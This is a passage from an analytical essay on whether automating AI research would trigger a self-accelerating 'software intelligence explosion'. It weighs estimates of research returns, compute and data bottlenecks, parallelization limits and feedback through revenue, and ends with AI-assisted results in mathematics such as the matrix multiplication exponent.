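Philosophers have debated the same question in more general terms. In 2010 David Chalmers defended the idea of a singularity using a premise he called the proportionality thesis. As Thorstad reports it, the thesis holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a gain of the same proportion in the ability to design intelligent machines. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, it can therefore design a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. If this continues for 73 generations, the machines will be about a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, assuming that intelligence can be measured on such a scale. In terms of the economic models, Chalmers assumes that r stays at or above 1.

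The word "always" matters a great deal. If each generation's percentage gain is instead nine-tenths of the previous one, the machines improve by 10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1, and so on. They keep improving forever but never become even three times as intelligent as the first. Thorstad's main objection is that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

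Chalmers supports his premise with the example of Alan Turing. He argues that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small but led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest years of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that the gains would stay proportionate through a long series of improvements. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. And if Turing could design one when others couldn't, the difference in design ability may not have been small. These objections are convincing and leave Chalmers's premise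 with almost no evidence.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish first, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. He argues that research likewise gets harder because of the problems themselves, not the researchers, so replacing people with AI would not remove the difficulty.

Thorstad also stresses how much growth the singularity hypothesis requires. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Rapid growth often levels off long before it reaches such a point. A model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis starts with a low probability, so its defenders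 need correspondingly strong evidence.

The best reply accepts the comparison with the pond but adds that each fish caught brings in more fishermen. Each fisherman catches less as the fish become scarce, but the total catch can still rise if the number of fishermen grows fast enough. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue similarly in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Models like theirs already include falling research productivity, as Thorstad recognises. To rule out an intelligence explosion, productivity would have to fall faster than the automated workforce grows. Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, doesn't show such a rapid fall, because r for chips was well above 1.

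Thorstad's argument also has less force against a limited acceleration. He disputes the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. A tenfold speed-up in AI progress falls between the two. Chan and colleagues calculate that this speed-up would take about eight and a half doublings of software quality, or a 360-fold improvement. By the GPT-2 measure, software quality has risen about 700-fold since 2019, so the loop would need no more improvement than has already happened. But AI companies achieved that improvement while adding huge numbers of researchers and chips, which a software loop could not do.

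Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The Elo scale partly explains this for chess and Go, because it turns exponential gains in the odds of winning into linear gains in rating, but it doesn't explain the result for weather prediction. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, published the following year, fits that description, although it covers mostly software tasks and is a doubtful measure of intelligence in general.

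Nobody has a good general argument that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in design ability, or that they never do. The philosophical dispute therefore comes down to the empirical question of what r is for AI research and how long it stays at that value.

### Estimating r from AI's own history

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for Epoch AI. Estimating r requires knowing how fast software quality has risen and how fast research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill used existing estimates of software progress in computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error).

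They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each subfield each year in the OpenAlex database. They then fitted the same equation that Chan and colleagues use, with a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values for r as well as a central estimate.

The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent intervals, which Chan and colleagues reproduce, are much wider:

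| Subfield | 90 per cent interval for r |
|---|---|
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| The other two subfields | 0.73 to 2.09, and 0.38 to 2.71 |

Taken at face value, the result for language models is good evidence that AI progress would accelerate after full automation. In the other two subfields, the data are compatible with either a runaway or a loop that quickly loses strength. Even these wide intervals for r understate the uncertainty, because they assume that the equation is right and that the number of papers is a good measure of research effort, and both assumptions are doubtful.

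Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from others. For example, many language models rely on residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. Whether this makes r too high or too low depends on how fast the missing effort grew. If it grew more slowly than the counted effort, total effort rose less than the estimate assumes, so each doubling of effort achieved more and r is too low. Ho and Whitfill suspect this is true of academic research, which companies draw on and which has probably grown more slowly than the companies' own research.

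The measure of progress is also crude. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each subfield, so they assumed the rate was constant. They call the evidence for this assumption quite weak, and note that reasoning models may have sped up progress. They also could not estimate λ and β separately with much confidence, which may explain the implausible average of 1.40 for λ. The ratio between λ and β is probably more reliable than either estimate alone.

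Other omissions could make the true value of r higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better software for using tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If one brilliant AI researcher can solve a problem that a million mediocre ones cannot, gains in capability are worth more than the estimates assume. However, the estimates measure training efficiency, while the number of automated researchers depends most directly on the efficiency of running them, and nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

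### When researchers and chips grow together

The most serious bias makes r look too high. While AI companies were hiring more researchers, they were also buying far more chips. An estimate that counts only the researchers attributes to them progress that depended partly on the chips.

Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this with a second estimate, based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Software efficiency was growing about 3-fold a year, OpenAI's spending on compute about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. In logarithms, which turn growth factors into rates, these are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, because it took up about two-thirds of the research budget, and staff the other third. The calculation is then

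r = 1.1 ÷ (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) = 0.96.

This is just below the threshold, but it applies when researchers and compute grow together. If AI supplied more research labour while the number of chips stayed fixed, only a third of the inputs would grow, and r would fall to about 0.3. The same correction reduces the estimates based on papers from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the correction puts all of their central estimates below 1.

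The correction depends heavily on how much credit compute deserves. The estimate of 1.9 stays above 1 if compute deserves less than about 47 per cent of the credit, but the estimate of 1.2 does so only if compute deserves less than about 17 per cent. A company's budget is an imperfect guide to that share because it reflects what managers think each input is worth while both are growing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour can replace compute at four leading AI developers, but the two versions of its model give conflicting answers.

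Growing compute can also exaggerate software progress because some algorithms are much more useful in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, brings large gains at high compute but relatively small ones at low compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Much of what looks like software progress may therefore have happened only because training runs kept growing.

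The logarithmic growth rate at small scale is about 44 per cent of the rate at the largest scale. If freezing the chip supply slowed software progress to that fraction of its current rate, the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.5 and 0.8, even without a correction for experiments. That is probably too pessimistic, because a company that stopped buying chips could still use its existing chips for very large training runs.

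Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example to show how limited training compute could stop a software loop. Suppose that a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by its software quality, but that any software quality above the compute level has no effect. When training compute is 100, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company can train on more compute.

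They also offer a more optimistic explanation of the same finding. Researchers may have focused on algorithms that work best at large scale because they knew their companies would keep buying chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, automated researchers could look for improvements of a different kind. Nobody can tell from the history of AI how many they would find, because the leading companies have never spent years improving software on a fixed stock of chips.

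### What happens if r is 0.8

Given these corrections, a value somewhat below 1 is quite plausible. The effect of a small difference between a value just above 1 and one just below it grows with every doubling. The table shows how many months have passed after each number of doublings, using the method of Chan and colleagues with β equal to 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| Doublings of software quality | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
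|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 14 | 23 | 30 |
| 10 | 17 | 45 | 91 |
| 15 | 18 | 68 | 212 |

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and the pace of software progress halves every five doublings. The fifteenth doubling comes after almost 18 years.

At present, r could be below 1 without anyone noticing a slowdown, because companies keep adding staff and chips. If r is 0.8 and research effort triples every year, software quality can grow about 2.4-fold a year indefinitely. The slowdown would appear only if companies stopped adding staff and chips and the loop had to supply all the growth in effort.

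Even then, AI could fit several years of software progress into one. Davidson and Houlden expect a fully automated workforce to speed up software progress immediately, with a median estimate of eightfold. Starting from that pace with an r of 0.8, the first ten doublings take about 11 months, compared with 45 months at the old pace. But the acceleration would not sustain itself. The pace keeps falling, and after a little more than two years it returns to its level before automation. By then, software would have made nearly six years of progress at the old pace.

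### The 15 per cent threshold

Estimates of r describe what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the work. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better software > 1.

The product measures how strongly one improvement in software leads to the next, and if it is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

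One estimate of the return to research is about 1, meaning that software efficiency doubled about once for each doubling of research effort. The estimate is based on software efficiency, the number of staff and the compute for experiments all roughly tripling every year.

A unit of capability is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The effect of better software on the score is estimated from how the scores of past models rose with training compute. The slope is about 6.5 points per unit of the natural log of compute, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. Doubling software efficiency is assumed to have the same effect, since it lets a company train a model as if it had twice the compute.

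With these values, the research gain per point must be at least

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.15,

or about 15 per cent. The reason is that doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points, and with a return of 1, research effort must double as well if the next improvement is to keep up the pace. Effort that doubles over 4.5 points grows by about 15 per cent per point. (Strictly, 0.15 is a continuous rate, which comes to nearly 17 per cent when it compounds point by point.) So if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive, the company would meet the condition.

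Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's researchers later said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

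This is a very rough calculation, and the survey was about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so it combines figures for two different models. The fourfold figure is also probably too high. Lower estimates of AI's effect make the loop weaker:

| Effect of AI over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold, from Anthropic's staff survey | 9% | 0.56 |
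| 2.5-fold, Kwa's estimate of researchers' output | 6% | 0.37 |
| 1.6-fold, AI's effect on Anthropic's pace implied by METR's report | 3% | 0.19 |

The last row is closest to what the condition requires, because research effort includes compute for experiments as well as labour. A strength of 0.19 is also roughly consistent with Naam's estimate that the loop must become five to ten times stronger. But METR's comparison covers a different period, and if the 1.6-fold effect came from a rise of only 8 points, the strength would be 0.38.

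The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. Published figures for software efficiency growth range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. If the higher figure is right and research effort tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The estimate of 9 per cent would then exceed it, but the two lower estimates in the table would not. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software progress hasn't sped up to match, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

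### Why the loop may be getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made researchers much more productive, while the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 barely helped them. A model that can't write working code saves no time even if it is better than its predecessor, but a small improvement in a model that nearly completes a researcher's tasks may save hours. They also take the 100-fold growth at OpenAI as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research.

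An average over 16 points hides any such rise. Suppose the gain per point was zero in February 2025 and increased steadily with each point. An average of 9 per cent would then mean it had reached about 17 per cent by the time of Opus 4.8, which is above the threshold. If AI's total effect was 2.5-fold instead of fourfold, the latest gain would be about 11 per cent, still below the threshold. Nobody has measured how the gain changed between models, so these figures only show how much the average could hide. Chan and colleagues similarly say that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold but that earlier gains had not reached it.

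The gain should also rise as AI takes over more of the research. In one version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the gain per point depends on how many extra AI workers a one-point improvement is worth and what share of the research budget goes on running AI. An older study of the trade-off between training and running models implies that one point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. To reach the threshold of 15 per cent, a company would therefore have to spend between about half and all of its research budget on running AI.

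Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, but no AI company publishes it. It could rise quickly if AI systems replaced human researchers, but it could not get close to the whole budget while research still needed expensive experiments.

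## Whether chips, data or waiting time would stop the acceleration

Besides experiments, automated researchers could run short of data to train new models, time for training runs to finish, and perhaps people to do whatever AI still did badly. The simple equation behind r leaves out these shortages, so the loop could stall even if r were well above 1.

### Whether thought can replace chips

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough spare chips for ten large experiments a month, one in ten of which leads to an improvement. It then replaces its staff with 10,000 automated researchers but buys no more chips. If every idea needs a large experiment, the company still finds one improvement a month, and thousands of ideas go untested. In this case, researchers and chips are what economists call complements. But the extra researchers might instead substitute for chips by studying old results,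 discarding weak ideas and designing tests that use a tenth of the computing. If the company could then run 100 small experiments a month and half of them succeeded, it would find 50 improvements a month.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table uses the standard economic formula, with equal weight on labour and chips, to show how much research effort would rise if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

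| σ | 1,000 times as much labour | A million times as much | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | About 250,000 | No limit |

Any value below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. At 0.5, the loop would stall almost as soon as it started, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that the loop could achieve a great deal before reaching it.

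Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software alone can cause a runaway only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But then progress would run away even with a constant human staff, which they consider fairly implausible. They tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, computing prices and research compute at four AI developers: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2023–2024). If chips can replace researchers, a company should buy much more computing per researcher when computing gets cheaper relative to wages.

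Companies did that, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

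A simple example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose the price of computing halves while the largest training run grows fourfold, so that an experiment the size of the largest run costs twice as much. Over the same period, companies spend a growing share of their research money on computing. If research depends on raw computing, companies are buying more of something that has become cheaper, which suggests that it can replace researchers. But if research depends on large experiments, the growing share is going to something that has become more expensive, which suggests that companies can't do without it.

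Some evidence favours the version with large experiments. If raw computing were the right unit, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, yet it changed completely. However, the data for this version are very weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90 per cent of its research and development compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. The method relies on changes over time, so using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but could badly distort the result if it shifted.

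The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They say their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but in their model a value of 0.89 puts a ceiling on research effort, though a high one.

The main way around a shortage of chips is to learn more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain of this kind raises the limit set by chips but does not remove it. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small tests. More efficient algorithms would not be enough by themselves, because they reduce the computing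 needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same proportion.

Some forecasts assume a strict compute bottleneck. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute, so growth in AI's time horizon is proportional to growth in compute and slows when compute growth slows. The model rules out a runaway through software alone by assumption, so it shows the consequences of a compute bottleneck but is not evidence that one exists.

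### Data that a computer can check

Developers have trained models largely on text from the internet and on examples that people wrote. According to Chan and colleagues, new internet data will probably not appear fast enough after 2028 to keep AI improving even at today's pace. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. An automated workforce might then find more efficient ways to train models but have too little data to train them on.

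In mathematics and programming, models can produce much of their own training data. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts. A program can check all 100 answers within minutes and pick out the correct one, and further training then makes the successful approach more likely. Once the model solves such problems one time in ten, it can start to solve somewhat harder ones, and the process can repeat. Without the automatic check, the model could not identify the correct answer.

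Parts of AI research also work this way. An agent can change a piece of training code, run it and see at once whether it is faster. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. A hundred candidate drugs might need a hundred sets of laboratory tests, and a promising result could still be luck. In management or politics, people may not agree on which attempts succeeded.

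A lack of data could therefore hold back most kinds of work without holding back the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a future in which AI surpasses people at improving algorithms but, for lack of data, not in other practical areas. But some questions in AI research are also slow to check. To find out whether a new design works at full scale, a company may have to train a full-size model, which takes a lot of computing and several months. Checking such questions automatically avoids the shortage of data but runs into a shortage of chips and time.

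The data shortage may also be less severe than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier argument that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data. If so, better software would relieve the shortage.

### Waiting for a training run

Chan and colleagues consider long training runs the most significant source of waiting time. If each new generation of AI takes at least three months to train, there can be at most four generations a year, however many researchers there are. They cite a July 2025 Epoch AI analysis, which forecast that training runs would likely stop getting longer by around 2027.

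Companies have a good reason to limit the length of a run when progress is fast. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. A longer run does more computing, but it has to start earlier, with older methods. If software quality grows at a steady rate g, a run of length d that ends on that date has an effective compute proportional to

d × e^(−gd).

For a training run that must end on a given date, effective compute is greatest when the run's length, d, is 1/g, where g is the exponential growth rate of software quality. That is about 1.44 times the doubling time of software quality. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the best length is about six and a half months, or less if the company also expects better chips. If software progress became ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about 20 days. A 20-day run would do less than a quarter of the computing of a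 three-month run ending on the same date, but it could start ten weeks later with methods almost 40 times as efficient. The resulting model would have about eight times the effective compute.

The need to retrain models from scratch would therefore slow an acceleration but would not necessarily stop it. A company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run instead of making the next model as capable as possible. Chan and colleagues make a similar point and add that a company could also keep improving the same model after its main training. They say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

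The length of training runs matters a lot for the fastest forecasts. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months on fixed computing power. If each training run took three months, six months would allow only two new generations, so a forecast like this depends on much shorter runs or on large gains without retraining. Ord shows in his work on generation times that an infinite pace of progress would require runs to shrink towards zero length. A tenfold pace would not require runs that short.

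### Work that a crowd cannot share

Even with short training runs and plenty of chips, adding researchers to a very large workforce might do little to speed up progress. The standard equations assume that every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

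Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has the same problem. Some computations in an experiment must wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find, and the tools available at any given time let only so many of them do this together.

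He therefore extends the usual model of research to include parallelization technology, his term for the capacity to divide and coordinate work. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the capacity to coordinate them. Suppose a company can run 20 million automated researchers but can coordinate only 200,000. A better algorithm that lets it run 40 million won't increase useful research effort until the company can coordinate more of them.

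The outcome depends on how fast that capacity grows. If it grows at least as fast as the workforce, r above 1 leads to a runaway, as usually predicted. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, the runaway still happens, but more slowly. If it grows only fast enough for steady exponential progress, automation may raise the pace once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Estimates of r are therefore less useful to people who expect a runaway than to those who doubt it. In Trammell's model, r above 1 no longer guarantees a runaway, although r below 1 still rules one out when inputs are fixed.

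Nobody has measured how fast this capacity grows. The problem might be mild at first, since automated researchers can start with identical knowledge and share their code and results instantly. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. He also notes that AI can speed up research without adding more researchers. Each copy could become more intelligent. AI systems currently think too much alike, but developers could eventually make teams of them think more differently from one another than people do. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but believes the usual evidence is too incomplete to predict when.

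Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. Researchers could see at what size extra agents start mostly repeating work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools. This would be a relatively cheap test of an assumption that matters a great deal, because going from a few thousand people to millions of AI systems would be a far larger increase in research effort than any used to estimate r.

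### Tasks that only people can do

AI might also fail to take over some essential part of research. If AI took over 80 per cent of the tasks and people moved to the remaining ones, research could rise at most 25-fold in the simple weak-link model that economists apply to whole economies.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Only the second effect can raise the 25-fold ceiling, which becomes 100-fold if the human share falls from 20 to 10 per cent. If halving the human share takes a fourfold improvement in technology, the ceiling rises in proportion to the technology, just as research effort does under full automation. A runaway could therefore begin while people were still essential, provided that AI kept taking over their remaining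 tasks fast enough. It would also need enough chips for experiments and training, which this model does not cover.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly find that several feedback effects can together overcome diminishing returns and make growth explosive, even if none is strong enough alone. Better AI software speeds up chip research, better chips run more AI systems, and those systems work on both software and chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research but only 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors, the equations reach a singularity within six years.

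In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the same work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that growth would become explosive if AI took over 13 per cent of tasks in every part of the economy, and that 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research helps growth far more than automating one in making ordinary goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in chip research.

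These low thresholds depend on the assumption that slow human tasks never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and believe such bottlenecks matter in reality. When they add bottlenecks to the model, extra AI workers contribute less and less, and explosive growth happens only if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. Growth that only just passes the threshold may also take many decades to reach infinity. So 13 per cent is better understood as a best case for acceleration than as a forecast. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress.

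### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of model development much more than others, which could produce an acceleration that soon stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Their example is a training method that requires two processes, so the total computation is the sum of what each uses. Suppose each uses 50 units, and AI can improve only one of them.

| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Total cost | Overall efficiency |
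|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1 |
| 2-fold | 75 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 55 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 2 |

The first doubling of one process's efficiency raises overall efficiency by a third. Once that process is 100 times as efficient, improving it further adds almost nothing, and progress stalls until somebody improves the other process. Before then, each gain could help AI find the next one faster, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration could hold for a while.

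A spurt can also end because the process itself reaches a limit. For example, the programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations might already use half of its theoretical capacity, in which case research could at most double their speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making models run more efficiently. They expect it to help less with designing new model architectures, where checking takes far more. The 52-fold speed-up that Claude Mythos Preview achieved on a piece of training code is the kind of gain that takes few resources to check. That is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace, since a temporary spurt and the start of a runaway acceleration could look the same for months. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know which parts of development AI was improving,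 and Cunningham and colleagues recommend documenting this. One spurt could also follow another if AI became good at improving one part of development after the next.

### The loop through money

A shortage of chips need not be permanent, because companies can use the revenue from better AI to buy more. Customers pay more for a better model, and the company spends that money on chips for training, experiments and automated researchers, which help it make the next model. Cunningham and colleagues say this cycle is self-evidently happening already at individual companies, and that it may speed up AI progress even without a large effect on the wider economy.

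In this model, the strength of this loop adds to that of the software loop, and acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. Rough estimates from Anthropic's data put the software loop at about 0.2 to 0.6. The loops through money would have to supply the remaining 0.4 to 0.8, and nobody has estimated whether they do. Their strength depends on what customers will pay for. If AI became much better at improving algorithms but little better at other work, revenue would not rise enough to buy many more chips.

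Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. But this growth doesn't measure the strength of the loop, because companies also buy chips with money from investors who expect future revenue.

The loop through money is slower than the software loop because each round includes selling a product, ordering and making chips, and building and powering data centres to house them. Extra spending helps only a little if every company spends more at once, since they would bid up the price of chips until manufacturers could expand. At ten times the recent pace, the world's stock of AI computing would have to double every three weeks. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the loops outside software may take five to 20 years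 to play out, compared with a few months for software. The slower loops may still be more dependable, as Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives chip production about an 80 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 50 per cent for software.

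## Whether faster AI progress becomes faster discovery in other fields

Even if no shortage of chips, data or time stopped the software loop and AI began to improve at ten times its present pace, other fields would not necessarily speed up with it. AI might become far better at improving AI but hardly better at anything else, and even a system that was good at everything would have to wait for the results of experiments. Discoveries that AI made or helped with in 2026 give some idea of how unevenly the gains spread.

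### Narrow and broad ability

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better software improves both AI's narrow ability to find better algorithms and its broad ability to do economically valuable work. Only the narrow ability feeds back into the next round of software improvements.

They measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Let *a* be the direct effect of existing software quality on the rate at which new improvements arrive, and let *n* be the strength of the loop through narrow ability. Software progress accelerates if

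a + n > 1.

Broad ability doesn't appear in this condition, so AI that could not run a laboratory or treat a patient could still produce a runaway in software. For broad ability to accelerate too, the condition is

a + n + s > 1,

where *s* measures how the effect of software on broad ability changes as the software gets better. If every 1 per cent gain in software quality helps other work as much as the last, *s* is zero and the two accelerate together. If the benefit shrinks, *s* is negative. The table takes a + n = 1.2 and s = −0.5, with every quantity equal to 1 at the start.

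| Doublings of software quality | Growth rate of software quality | Effect of a 1 per cent software gain on broad ability | Growth rate of broad ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

After ten doublings, software quality is growing four times as fast as at the start, while broad ability is growing at only an eighth of its starting rate. These values are invented, because nobody has measured *s* for broad ability. For AI capability in general, Cunningham and colleagues guess that the equivalent figure is close to zero, since scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. But the benchmarks in the index mostly test work that is easy to score, so its scores might rise the same way whether or not broad ability was keeping up.

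Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that dividing acceleration into narrow and broad is also a simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably cover everything that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and it could spread to other fields. For example, a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it to solve old puzzles in mathematics while messier fields move slowly. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly predicts that formal and theoretical fields may speed up first because checking a result there takes so few resources.

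### Matrix multiplication

Mathematics is the easiest place to test this prediction, because a computer can check a proof. In the programming language Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and the computer accepts it only if every step follows.

One of the clearest results of 2026 concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications for two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969 by sharing work between the entries. By 2024, mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be less than 2, since the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

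In late September 2026 an internal OpenAI model brought the exponent below 2.258, and on 2 October OpenAI released a proof that 2.25 is achievable. Both results were for complex numbers. On 24 November OpenAI released a second, 111-page proof that no method can do better over any number system of the relevant kind. It shows that if a faster method existed, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate argument shows that such networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so the faster method can't exist.

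People checked the first half by proving it again. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every number system of that kind. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had written out the method for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. There is a Lean proof for the exact value of 9/4. It leaves out algorithms that use division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems.

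This was a huge improvement, but it is almost useless for calculating a speed-up. The best exponent was 2.376 in 1990 and fell by about 0.005 over the next 34 years. At that pace, going from 2.371 to 2.25 would have taken around 800 years, and the model did it within months. But the exponent can't fall any further, so by the same measure the rate of progress from now on will be zero.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that on the way to its answer, the model also proved that any circuit that tests whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. Earlier results of this kind had shown only growth in proportion to the list. Nobody at OpenAI noticed that the proof settled a question open since the 1970s, but two outside mathematicians spotted it when they read the paper. This proof is a better sign of a faster field than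 the exponent is, because it shows that the techniques could settle a second question, which nobody had asked the model.

### The unit distance problem and what followed

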